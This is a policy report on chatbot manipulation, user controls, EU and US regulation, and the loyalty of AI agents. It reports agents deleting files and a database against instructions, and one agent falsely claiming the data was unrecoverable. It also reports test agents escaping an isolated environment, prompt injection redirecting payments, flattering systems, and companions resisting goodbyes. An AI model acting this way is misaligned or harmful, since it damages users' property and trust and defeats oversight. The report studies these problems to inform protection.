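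### What people can set

The main assistants gained many of their controls in 2025. By then, ChatGPT users could read and delete the facts it had saved about them, turn memory off, or open a temporary chat that didn't use or add to memory. Anthropic gave Claude incognito chats and a memory summary that users could edit. In August, Google added temporary chats to Gemini and began using people's past conversations by default. In December, OpenAI let users turn ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm up or down.

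Controls on time are weaker. OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025. They appear during long sessions with a question about whether it's a good time to stop, and users can dismiss them with one tap. Character.AI had announced a similar notice in December 2024, to appear after an hour of use.

Companion apps also have features that encourage people to use them more. Joshi and colleagues show that Replika rewards people who log in every day for a week. Users can spend the rewards on clothes and furniture for the character, or on changes to its personality. They don't think such features are always harmful, but they want developers to let users opt out and to tell them what the features are for.

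| Area | What Joshi and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| Memory and data | Collect only what the service needs. Leave personalisation and model training off until the user opts in. Let people review, restrict, export and delete what the company holds |
| Manner | Offer a choice of emotional styles, with examples of what each one implies. Include a version with no social or emotional layer, possibly as the default |
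| Time | Let conversations end instead of prolonging them. Show people how long and how often they use the service and what they talk about, and give them tools to manage their time |
| Leaving | Make deletion simple, with no guilt-inducing prompts and no irreversible penalties, such as barring the person's email address from a new account |
| Spending | Don't mention the user's bond with the chatbot when selling an upgrade |

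### Memory

Turning memory off may protect people from persuasion less than they expect. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people were only slightly more likely to follow GPT-4o's advice when it had their personal details. Turning memory off more clearly helps against overreach. If a woman mentions her divorce while writing to her landlord, an assistant with memory off won't bring it up when she asks for holiday suggestions three months later.

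Deleting memories is easy to get wrong. In 2025, deleting a ChatGPT conversation did not delete the facts ChatGPT had saved from it, which the user had to remove separately. If Marta's assistant worked that way, it would keep her remark about noise after she deleted the Lisbon conversation.

Some privacy settings also come with a penalty. Joshi and colleagues cite users who lost their chat history after withdrawing consent to the use of their data as an example of coercive design. Such penalties can discourage people from changing their privacy settings. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, wants to rule out these trade-offs. Its position paper, *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat, 2026), proposes that services be non-personalised by default, with every function intact.

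Memory also makes it harder to leave a companion that has two years of someone's confidences. Joshi and colleagues warn that a company could threaten to erase those memories unless the user pays, though they haven't seen a chatbot do this. They do report that some people were upset when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. One user called the retirement "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond". Letting users export saved facts to a competitor would reduce a company's hold over them, although it wouldn't recreate a character's manner.

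### A less flattering or less human manner

The people who most need a less flattering chatbot may be the least likely to choose one, because someone a chatbot has just reassured has little reason to change its settings to get blunter answers. *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a chatbot bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes research published in *Science* which found that AI systems endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. After a single conversation with a flattering system, participants were surer that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. Yet people came to trust such systems more and wanted to keep using them.

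Turning a warmth setting down from high to medium might make a user more attached. In the AI Security Institute research that Gausen describes, moderately relationship-seeking systems produced stronger attachment than more extreme ones. If the same is true of warmth settings, only the lowest position would clearly help. Nobody seems to have tested this on a commercial product.

This supports the plain version that Joshi and colleagues suggest, and perhaps making it the default in general-purpose assistants. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* criticizes chatbots for often starting intimate relationships with people who only wanted an assistant. A plain default would take away nothing these people had asked for. Companion apps are a harder case because their users came for the emotional manner.

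People can also write their own settings. ChatGPT, for example, accepts standing instructions that apply to every conversation, and Marta could use them to ask for a table of prices and ratings whenever she compares products. In *Just Ask for a Table*, prompts of this kind greatly reduced sponsored recommendations. A standing instruction would apply even when she isn't suspicious, but she has to know what to ask for.

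### Time limits and exits

Experience with phones suggests that reminders alone do little. In 2024, NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported on internal TikTok documents about a prompt that teenagers saw after 60 minutes on the app. With the prompt, their average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107.

Limits that people choose for themselves seem to work better. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment with about 2,000 Android users, some of whom were given an app for setting their own daily limits. Over 12 weeks, that group spent about 22 minutes a day less on social media, browsing and YouTube, or about 16%. The two results come from different people and apps, so they don't prove that choosing the limit made the difference. But the Android users had decided in advance how much was enough, while the teenagers could dismiss a message they hadn't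 asked for and carry on.

A time limit is harder to keep on a companion app because the user has to say goodbye to a character. If the character can reply to the goodbye, it may send the kind of "one more thing" message that De Freitas and colleagues tested. An exit button that closes the chat without generating a reply would avoid this and would be easy to build.

Joshi and colleagues also want users to be able to report a chatbot that keeps resisting the end of a conversation, and companies to use those reports to evaluate their models. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat would have services show people how much time they spent, which prompts were meant to keep them engaged, and how the company had personalised those prompts. That would tell a user more than a timer, which shows the same two hours whether they were planning a trip or trying to end a conversation.

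### Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act

Some of these controls may become compulsory in the EU. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal from November 2026, includes addictive design among its targets. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. It now appears in this proposal and in the proposed KIDS Act on children's online safety.

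Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and "certain AI interactions", and says the article largely requires companies to provide an off switch. Stanciuc (2026), in the news report *Digital Fairness Act*, says the duty covers features "designed, or reasonably foreseen," to encourage compulsive use.

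The words "reasonably foreseen" matter for chatbots. A company may be able to say truthfully that it never designed its companion to plead with users who say goodbye, because the model learned to do this in training. But once researchers had measured the effect, the company would find it harder to say that it couldn't have foreseen it.

Among AI features, Replika's daily rewards most clearly meet the test, since they are a form of streak. The teasers that ChatGPT has put at the end of answers, offering to reveal more "if you want", are a likely candidate, and Joshi and colleagues classify them with autoplay and infinite scrolling. Manipulative farewells probably meet the test too. Memory and a warm tone are much less certain. Both can keep people using a service longer, but they can also make it more useful, and a company would surely argue that it offers them for that reason.

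Even where the article clearly applied, regulators would have to decide what "off" means. They can easily see whether a streak has disappeared, but to test whether a model has stopped pressing users to stay, they would have to say goodbye to it a few hundred times, much as De Freitas and colleagues did in their audit, with the setting on and then again with it off.

Other parts of the proposal would strengthen the switch. Under Article 3, continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", a type of choice protected by this branch of consumer law. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a clarification of how the existing rules have come to be read. The change would make it harder for a company to argue that consumer law doesn't cover an extra hour with a free chatbot because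 nobody bought anything. The paper also lists Article 29, which would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. A switch hidden five menus deep might break that rule. The Commission could also update Article 17 without passing a new law, which would be useful if companies design chatbots to hold attention in ways not yet listed.

### The dispute over defaults

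An off switch helps only the people who use it, so critics of Article 17 have focused on its default setting. In early 2025 the Commission was considering going further, with measures that included disabling engagement features by default, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That November the European Parliament also asked for this, but only for minors, according to the Digital Fairness Act Newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*.

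In its impact assessment, the Commission considered turning off attention-maximising features for everyone but rejected the option. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the reasons included disruption to business models and to consumers' experience. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) quotes the consumer protection commissioner, Michael McGrath, presenting the resulting proposal as "more choice and control for consumers".

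The worry about consumers' experience has some basis, because a single default can't suit everyone. Some people enjoy streaks, and what people want can change with what they are doing, as it did for some users of the Dark Pita browser extension.

Defaults have large effects even on people who could easily change them. *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) describes an online experiment in which 42% of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in and 82% when they had to opt out, though either answer took one click.

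The effect of a default is lopsided because the company wants people to use the feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people use a companion app with streaks, and half of them would rather not have streaks. If streaks start on, the company has no reason to mention the switch, and perhaps one in ten of the people who would want it finds it, so 450 people are left with a feature they don't want. If streaks start off, the company will advertise them, and perhaps six in ten of the people who would enjoy them turn them on, so 200 people miss out. Missing out on streaks is also a smaller loss than feeling compelled to open an app every day.

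Domínguez de Olazábal compares the off switch to cookie banners. Companies made cookie consent hard to navigate, people got tired of it, and their frustration became an argument for weakening the privacy rules. The same could happen to Article 17 if every app adds another set of confusing controls.

The comparison supports only part of EDRi's case. EU law already requires consent for most tracking cookies, so they are supposed to be off by default. The problem was how companies asked people to turn them on. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) found in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* that removing the refusal button from a banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. If streaks were off by default, a companion app could pressure users to turn them on in the same way, and the request might come from a character the user is fond of.

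A better default also needs rules on how companies may ask users to change it. The proposal would already ban repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat would add a requirement that refusing take no more effort than accepting.

An app could also have no default, and instead ask each new user to choose between two equal buttons and remember the answer. When Johnson and Goldstein asked their question without a default, 79% agreed to donate, close to the figure for opting out. The low figure for opting in therefore seems to reflect the form more than people's views on donation. Before the law is final, the Commission could run a similar test on streaks or companion farewells to see which default is closer to what users choose when they have to decide.

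For now, the main evidence about what people want is the Commission's public consultation. Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* (2025) reports that 72% of respondents wanted new binding rules. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred letting consumers opt in to such features. The second figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, and people who answer consultations tend to care about the subject, so neither figure describes Europeans in general. The second figure still weakens the claim that these features should be on by default for consumers' sake, since many of the consumers who responded said they would rather choose.

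Domínguez de Olazábal also suggests that some of the features in Article 17 may already be unlawful as manipulation, and worries that a company might defend them by arguing that anyone who objected could have used the off switch.

### People who expect to be manipulated

People have to think they can avoid a feature before they will look for a way to turn it off. For *Resisting the "Matrix"*, Sánchez Chamorro (2025) interviewed 19 people aged 17 to 28 in Spain whom a charity considered at risk of social exclusion. Most were migrants. The participants tried to book a flight on Ryanair's website and buy something from the clothing retailer Shein. They then described times when they had felt deceived or manipulated online, and looked at sketches of manipulative pages, such as a hotel site warning that rooms were running out.

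The participants had strategies for resisting manipulative designs, but they had also come to see those designs as a normal part of being online. A person who thinks nagging is just how apps work is unlikely to look for a setting that stops it. The 2023 interviews were about websites, and 19 people are too few to show how common this attitude is. Still, the charity's psychologists said that participants often lacked a support network, and lacking one might also lead someone to turn to a companion chatbot and find it hard to leave.

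Explaining the designs may not be enough to change what people do. Sánchez Chamorro cites a controlled study by Strycharz and colleagues in which teaching people about personalisation did not get them to use the opt-outs. In another, by Klütsch and colleagues, people who learned about the manipulative design of a cookie banner while using it did not consent any less. Both results are evidence for protective defaults over better-publicised switches.

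### A pause the user doesn't choose

A person in a mental health crisis may be unable to change a setting. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, California's AB 1988 would pause a companion chatbot's replies in some of these cases without the user having to ask.

1. The company monitors conversations for statements that reasonably indicate a wish to harm oneself or someone else. It has to consider the context and can't rely on keywords alone.
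2. The first such statement brings up a warning, with contact details for the 988 crisis line. The warning tells the user that a second statement within 72 hours will pause the chat.
3. After a second statement, the chatbot stops replying. A message explains that the pause is meant to interrupt rumination and encourages the user to contact a person.
4. Someone working for the company reads the exchange and decides what to do under its published policy. They may end the pause, close the account or alert a suitable contact or authority.

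The company may not describe the pause as a punishment or offer the user a diagnosis. California already requires companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, so the bill mainly adds the mandatory pause and the human reader.

Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, a nonprofit, sponsored the bill. The California Broadband & Video Association opposed it because the bill's definition of a companion chatbot, taken from existing state law, seemed too broad. According to the committee's analysis, general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can fall under that definition. The bill came before the committee in April 2026 and would go to the Health Committee next if it passed.

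The pause needs no effort from the user, but it raises false alarms as other monitors do, and its mistakes do more harm. Requiring two statements is a limited safeguard, because the same people are likely to be flagged wrongly more than once. Someone writing a crime novel with a chatbot's help could set off the detector every evening and then have to wait until a member of staff had read the chapter.

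The bill's cutoff would also apply to only one company's chatbot. When a companion chatbot goes silent, a person in distress might call 988 or might open a different app. The bill could save lives in the first case and do harm in the second if the other app handles the conversation worse.

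## Keeping AI agents within the user's instructions and interests

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted his autumn syllabus and a year of constitutional law lecture notes, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). Baude recovered the files only because Dropbox had kept old versions that Claude couldn't reach. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the agent apologised for its "own carelessness".

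More careful instructions might not have helped. In September, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, although its user had told it to change only a test copy. Cross traces the accident to a Windows feature that can make a folder stored in one place appear inside another, which led Claude to misjudge where the test copy ended. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that this agent also apologised.

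Neither accident involved manipulation. Warnings and labels help people judge what a system writes, but an agent can cause damage before the user has anything to read. Protection against overreach therefore has to limit what the agent can do or make its actions reversible.

### Limits on what an agent can do

The most reliable limit is to give the agent access only to what the task requires. If Claude had been able to write only to a copy of one document, it could have ruined only the copy. A model may misinterpret an instruction such as "change only the test copy", but if it lacks permission to change other files, the operating system will block the change whatever the model concludes.

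Someone has to decide in advance what the task requires, though, and a person who finds this tedious will probably share the whole folder. Technical barriers can also have gaps. The law firm DWT (2026) recounts how agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents were far more advanced than a shopping assistant, but future assistants may get past barriers that stop today's.

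For purchases, the simplest permission is a spending limit. Marta's budget in Lisbon was €140 a night, so she could give a booking agent a card capped at €560 for the four nights. The €520 guesthouse would go through, but the bank would decline the €660 Alder hotel, even if the agent had decided the booking was justified. A cap doesn't check quality, though, so a noisy €550 room would also go through. Without a cap, a vague request such as DWT's example, "book a good hotel in New York", could produce a much more expensive booking than the user expected.

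An agent can also stop and ask for approval before a step that is hard to reverse, such as a payment, a deletion or an email. This would have kept the man who asked for the cheapest coffee grinder from buying one. But the software has to recognise which steps are irreversible, and renumbering pages doesn't sound irreversible. An approval prompt would have helped Baude only if it had appeared at the deletion step and named the files.

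Activity logs let people find out afterwards what an agent did. They are most useful when software outside the agent keeps them, because the agent's own account can be wrong. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. It then told him the data couldn't be restored, but he restored it. Even a complete log of actions won't explain why the agent took them. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, notes that reliable explanations of an agent's reasoning aren't available yet.

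Baude and Lemkin both recovered through undo, which takes little effort from the user if backups run automatically. The backups have to be somewhere the agent can't write to. An agent with access to a television production server reportedly wiped a finished season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending a confidential email that the recipient has already read.

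A stop button works only if the user can react faster than the agent acts. In the September accident, files disappeared at about 466 a second, so a user who took ten seconds to notice and click would have lost more than 4,600. The button is more useful when an agent spends an hour comparing insurance policies and the user sees it making a mistake. It should cut off the agent's access to files and accounts, because a typed request to stop is one more instruction the model has to interpret.

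### Approving without reading

People grant nearly all the requests in approval prompts. This weakens what looks like the safest of these controls, in which an agent does nothing important without the user's consent. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

A careful reader would approve 93% of requests if 93% were sensible, so that approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading. To measure attention, a company would have to mix in requests that users ought to refuse and count how many they refused, which is the same idea as discernment.

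In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues directly measured whether people installing phone apps paid attention to the list of permissions shown beforehand. Only 17% of participants did, and only 3% of the people surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. An agent's requests may get more attention because they concern a task the person has just set, but they also come far more often.

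As people gain experience with an agent, they tend to approve fewer steps individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose above 40% among people with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in, which may be a sensible use of attention. But most of them were programmers, who can recognise a bad command, while someone whose agent is cancelling an energy contract may not be able to recognise a mistake.

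Designers have tried several ways to make agents ask for permission less often. Anthropic confined Claude Code to a sandbox, which limits its access to files and the internet, and let it work freely inside. The company's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. An agent can also present its whole plan for approval before it starts, or work on a copy that the user inspects before it replaces the original. Either of these last two approaches would have suited Baude's syllabus.

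A second model can also check an agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier blocks actions that go beyond what the user asked. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and it missed about nine (17%). It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It is probably better than a user who approves everything and worse than one who reads every request carefully. Unlike the monitors that only warn, it can stop an action, so its misses matter more than its false alarms.

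### The duty of loyalty

Suppose Marta asks her agent for a central hotel with a pool for under €170 a night. It books the Alder at €165 because the Alder pays a commission, even though a cheaper hotel with a pool was available nearby. The agent has stayed within its permissions, its budget and her instructions, so none of the controls above would block the booking. Goodman uses the term "double agents" for assistants that work for a platform at the user's expense.

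The law has dealt with this problem in human agents for centuries. A client can't easily check a lawyer's work and has to reveal private matters to get help, so the law makes the lawyer a fiduciary, someone who must put the client's interests first. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that many digital companies are in a similar position, because they invite trust and know a great deal about their users, who know little about them. Balkin would ask less of these companies than of a doctor. They could still earn money from users' data, but they couldn't use it to betray those users. Goodman describes a version of the proposal by Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain in which companies could share users' data only with those who accepted similar rules.

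Later proposals apply loyalty to the AI system itself. In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues propose that developers design systems to minimise conflicts of interest and make the remaining ones visible to users. Loyalty matters more for agents than for the services Balkin first had in mind, such as search pages, because a disloyal agent can make a bad choice for the user rather than only offer one.

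A bill in the US Senate would turn the idea into law. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026, after publishing a draft in June. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) sets out the draft's duties in section 3(g). An agent could not

- benefit itself to the user's detriment,
- cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm,
- act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, or
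- pass its authority to another agent without the user's specific and revocable consent.

It would also have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records for the user. Section 3(h) prevents anyone from waiving these duties, so a company couldn't remove them in its terms and conditions. Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before their agents could use the largest platforms. The bill was still in a Senate committee when DWT reviewed it.

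Loyalty is difficult to check. As Goodman points out, an agent has to infer much of what its user wants, and a plausible but mistaken inference can look just like favouritism. If Marta's agent says it chose the Alder because she seemed to value comfort, nobody can refute that from one booking. An auditor would have to repeat the test for intent over several hundred requests, moving the commission between hotels.

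### Whether a company can be loyal to its users

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen criticized Balkin's idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They mainly argue that it would divide directors' loyalties. Most large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders. A company such as Facebook makes money by holding people's attention and selling access to it. If what is good for shareholders is bad for users, its directors can't be loyal to both. Khan and Pozen think this conflict is built into Facebook's business. A doctor may be tempted to order an unnecessary test, but medicine doesn't depend on patients staying ill.

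They also feared that a vague duty would give these companies a respectable title without reducing their power. Legislators might then neglect stronger measures, such as breaking up companies or restricting targeted advertising.

Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors' duties to shareholders have never required breaking the law. A company must pay the minimum wage even when shareholders would gain from paying less, and a duty to users would limit the pursuit of profit in the same way. He also saw no need to choose between fiduciary duties and competition law.

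The reply answers the claim that the two duties are legally incompatible. It is weaker against the practical objection, because a company can comply with a minimum wage and carry on as before, while a strict duty of loyalty might forbid the activity that pays for the service. Khan and Pozen could fairly say that anyone who wants to forbid that activity should propose it openly. The dispute then depends on how strict the duty is, since a weak version leaves advertising untouched and changes little, while a strong one amounts to regulating the business model.

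The strong version is easier to imagine for AI agents because users already pay subscriptions for some of them. This gives the provider good reason to serve its users well, so Khan and Pozen's objection is much weaker in these cases. It still applies fully to a free assistant whose revenue comes from advertisers.

### Assistants that earn advertising or commission

Under section 3(j) of the draft AI AGENT Act, providers could still charge users a fee or show contextual advertising, which is based on the current page or request rather than a profile of the person. They might also be able to earn affiliate commissions, as long as the agent didn't put the user's interests below its own. DWT expects the duties to strain businesses based on profiling and push them toward subscriptions and flat fees. That could leave people who can't afford a subscription with no agent, or with one that meets a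 looser reading of the duty.

A simple model gives an idea of how much damage a commission can do. Suppose an agent scores each hotel by $u$, its value to Marta in euros after she has paid for it, plus a weight $w$ times the commission $c$, and picks the hotel with the highest score. If it picks the Alder ($A$) over the guesthouse ($G$), then $u_A + w c_A \ge u_G + w c_G$, and therefore

$$u_G - u_A \le w\,(c_A - c_G).$$

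The left side is Marta's loss, which can't exceed the difference between the two commissions times the weight the agent gives them. Suppose the Alder pays a commission of 15% of its €165 rate, or €24.75, and the guesthouse pays none. An agent that values a euro for its provider as much as a euro for Marta ($w = 1$) would cost her at most €24.75 a night. To make her overpay by €35, it would have to value a euro for its provider more than 1.4 times as much as one for her.

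One possible remedy is to have every hotel pay the same amount per booking. The difference in the formula would then be zero, so the agent would have no reason to favour one hotel over another, whatever the weight. But it would still have a reason to prefer a booking to no booking, and so to discourage Marta from staying with a friend.

Advertising has no such ceiling, because it pays for attention and information over months. Goutbeek (2026) argues in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* that advertising gives companies reasons to make assistants agreeable and humanlike, encourage attachment so that users don't switch, and draw out intimate details that make targeting more valuable. OpenAI has promised to label the advertisements in ChatGPT and keep them separate from the answers. Such a promise protects Marta from a paid hotel recommendation, but the company could still train the assistant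 to keep her talking, even if advertisers never influence its answers.

Goutbeek therefore wants the EU to restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. This would be hard to apply because, as his own account shows, many people start with productivity tasks and gradually turn to the same assistant for support. A company would have to monitor conversations for signs of distress, such as a panic attack, to know when to remove the ads. Removing ads from all general-purpose assistants would be simpler, but companies would then need another way to fund the free version.

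### What the Digital Fairness Act would require

Articles 26 and 27 of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act cover shopping agents. Article 3 calls them automated systems, meaning software that can make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts, without human intervention. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (William Fry, Legal 500, 2026) explains that the rules apply to both a shop's own assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops. According to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the definition may also include simpler tools that follow fixed rules, and it applies even if the user approves every purchase.

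Under Article 26, the agent's provider would have to ask each consumer, at first use, to choose one of three settings:

1. The consumer confirms every contract.
2. The consumer confirms only some contracts, using criteria such as a maximum price.
3. The agent concludes contracts without asking.

The consumer could change the setting at any time, and the provider would have to confirm the choice in a lasting form, such as an email. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to give the main facts about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity. Consumers would keep all their consumer rights even if they gave the agent full autonomy.

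The middle setting looks the most useful. Marta could let the agent book anything refundable under €140 and have it ask her about the rest. She would see few prompts, each about something unusual, and would be more likely to read them.

Under Article 26(4)(b), if the provider receives payment for proposing a contract or has any conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whichever setting the consumer has chosen. William Fry's lawyers describe this as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification. An agent funded by subscriptions could act without asking, while one funded by commissions would have to ask every time.

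The rule may do little to inform people. It relies on approval prompts, which people mostly accept, and on disclosing sponsorship, which had little effect in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Marta would learn from the prompt that Alder pays a commission. She needs to know about the cheaper guesthouse, but nothing in the published accounts of the article suggests that the prompt would have to include it.

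Requiring agents to ask for confirmation when they have a conflict of interest may work better as a burden on the provider than as a disclosure to the user. People use agents to avoid interruptions, so an agent that keeps interrupting is a worse product than a rival without conflicts. That gives companies a reason to give up commissions even if no consumer ever reads a disclosure. This incentive would be weak if confirming took one tap, or if every agent on the market earned commissions.

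| | AI AGENT Act (US bill) | Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 (EU proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | The agent may not benefit itself to the user's detriment | Allowed if the agent discloses the conflict and the consumer confirms the contract |
| Can the user agree to less protection? | No | Yes, one contract at a time |
| Records | Real-time records of the agent's actions, available to the user | Lasting confirmation of the chosen setting |
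| Entry to the market | Registration with the FTC before using large platforms | No registration in the published summaries |

The American duty is stricter, but enforcing it requires proof that the agent put itself first. Under the European rule, a regulator only has to find the payment and check whether the agent asked. The European rule is therefore much easier to enforce, but it also covers harmless commissions.

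The proposed European rules have gaps. Article 26 doesn't cover financial services, where an agent that acts against its user's interests could do some of the most expensive damage. Senator Warner singled out that sector in June, saying that financial agents should owe a duty of loyalty "like that of other fiduciaries" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Article 27 relaxes the duties to provide information when software acts on both sides of a sale. Parliament and the Council had yet to take positions on the proposal when EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) appeared. The rules would apply only 12 months after the final law enters into force.

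### A personal agent as a shield

A loyal agent might actively help its user as well as avoid harming them. Goodman suggests that independent agents could help people get past dark patterns, find the best deals and check facts on a large scale. This hope is reasonable because an agent doesn't get tired or embarrassed, and it can read the terms of forty hotels in less time than a person takes to read one.

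Experiments so far give limited support for this. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built *DECEPTICON*, a set of 700 web tasks that each contain a dark pattern, such as an extra product already in the basket. The patterns steered leading agents to the outcome the designer wanted in more than 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models, and models that spent longer reasoning, did worse. Warnings in the agents' instructions and separate guard models didn't reliably help.

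Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gap between people and agents in *SusBench* than Cuvin and colleagues found in *DECEPTICON*. They inserted dark patterns into 55 real consumer websites and tested five agents and 29 people. Both groups tended to miss preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, and both coped better with more obvious pressure. The difference between the studies may come from the pages, since Cuvin and colleagues generated 600 of their 700 tasks. Agents did not clearly outperform people in either study.

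One reason agents can act against a user's interests is that they try to finish the task. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen et al., 2025) found that agents often failed to recognise dark patterns, and tended to put completing the task first even when they did recognise them. If a site requires a newsletter subscription before checkout, for example, subscribing is the quickest way to complete the order. Human supervision helped agents avoid more of these patterns, but it was tiring, and people focused so closely on the agent's current step that they could miss things elsewhere on the page. Needing constant supervision also removes most of the convenience of using an agent.

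Sellers can target agents directly. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which customers' agents bought from businesses' agents, some of them dishonest. The dishonest sellers used fake credentials, false claims of popularity and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the agent reads). Prompt injection redirected all payments from three models, including GPT-4o, to the dishonest sellers, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every tactic. Many agents also strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, which rewards the fastest seller rather than the best one.

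Those models date from 2025, and current ones are far more capable, but it is less certain that they protect users better. More capable models were more vulnerable in *DECEPTICON*, while in Microsoft's market a leading model resisted manipulation best. Training against manipulation probably matters more than general ability. Agents may also respond to labels better than people do. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that shopping agents tended to mark down products with a "sponsored" tag, which people often ignore. The same agents favoured products endorsed by a platform, so a platform could get around this by replacing the "sponsored" tag with an endorsement.

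An AI agent also can't protect a user on a shopping site that blocks it. Amazon obtained a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, but a US appeals court vacated it in 2026. Lawyers at William Fry report that the court treated the user who directs the agent as the person accessing Amazon's systems under a federal computer crime law. The AI AGENT Act would go further and require platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers to admit registered agents on fair terms. Without such access, Amazon's customers might have to rely on Amazon's own assistant.

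Even an agent that gains access to a website has little legal protection there. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a 2026 paper by the law professor Christoph Busch, points out that EU law protects consumers from dark patterns but offers no equivalent protection for agents acting on their behalf. Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act would ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate "consumers". A shop that hid an instruction in text that only software can read could argue that it had deceived no consumer, even though the consumer would pay for any resulting purchase.

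## Laws that forbid manipulative design

A ban on manipulative design can protect people who don't notice the manipulation. If the law forbids Marta's travel assistant from secretly favouring Alder hotels, and the company obeys, she doesn't have to read a label, heed a warning or find a setting. A regulator, rather than the user, has to spot and prove any manipulation. How well the ban works then depends largely on what the regulator has to prove.

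### What the AI Act's ban requires

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the Commission's guidelines break each ban into conditions, and a system is illegal only if it meets all of them. The ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), has four main conditions.

1. *Technique.* The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
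2. *Distortion.* The technique materially changes how people behave, or aims to.
3. *Impaired decision.* It does this by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. *Significant harm.* The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act's ban can cover a chatbot that learned to flatter in training, even though the word "purposefully" seems to require a person with a plan. The preamble says that the company need not have intended any harm, and the guidelines accept that a model can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or from user feedback. The preamble also covers people who recognise a technique but can't resist it, so manipulation doesn't have to be hidden to fall under the Act, although philosophers dispute whether it must be hidden to count as manipulation.

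Distortion is probably the easiest condition to prove, because an effect is enough. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the article as applying to techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. A regulator could compare the system with an honest version of it in an experiment like those on companion farewells or sponsored books.

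The third condition asks what people would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe for a single person. It is possible to estimate it for a group. Let $q_1$ be the share of people who choose the promoted option when the system pushes it, and $q_0$ the share who choose it when the system doesn't. If the pushing puts nobody off, then among those who chose the promoted option, the share who did so because of it is

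$$\frac{q_1 - q_0}{q_1}.$$

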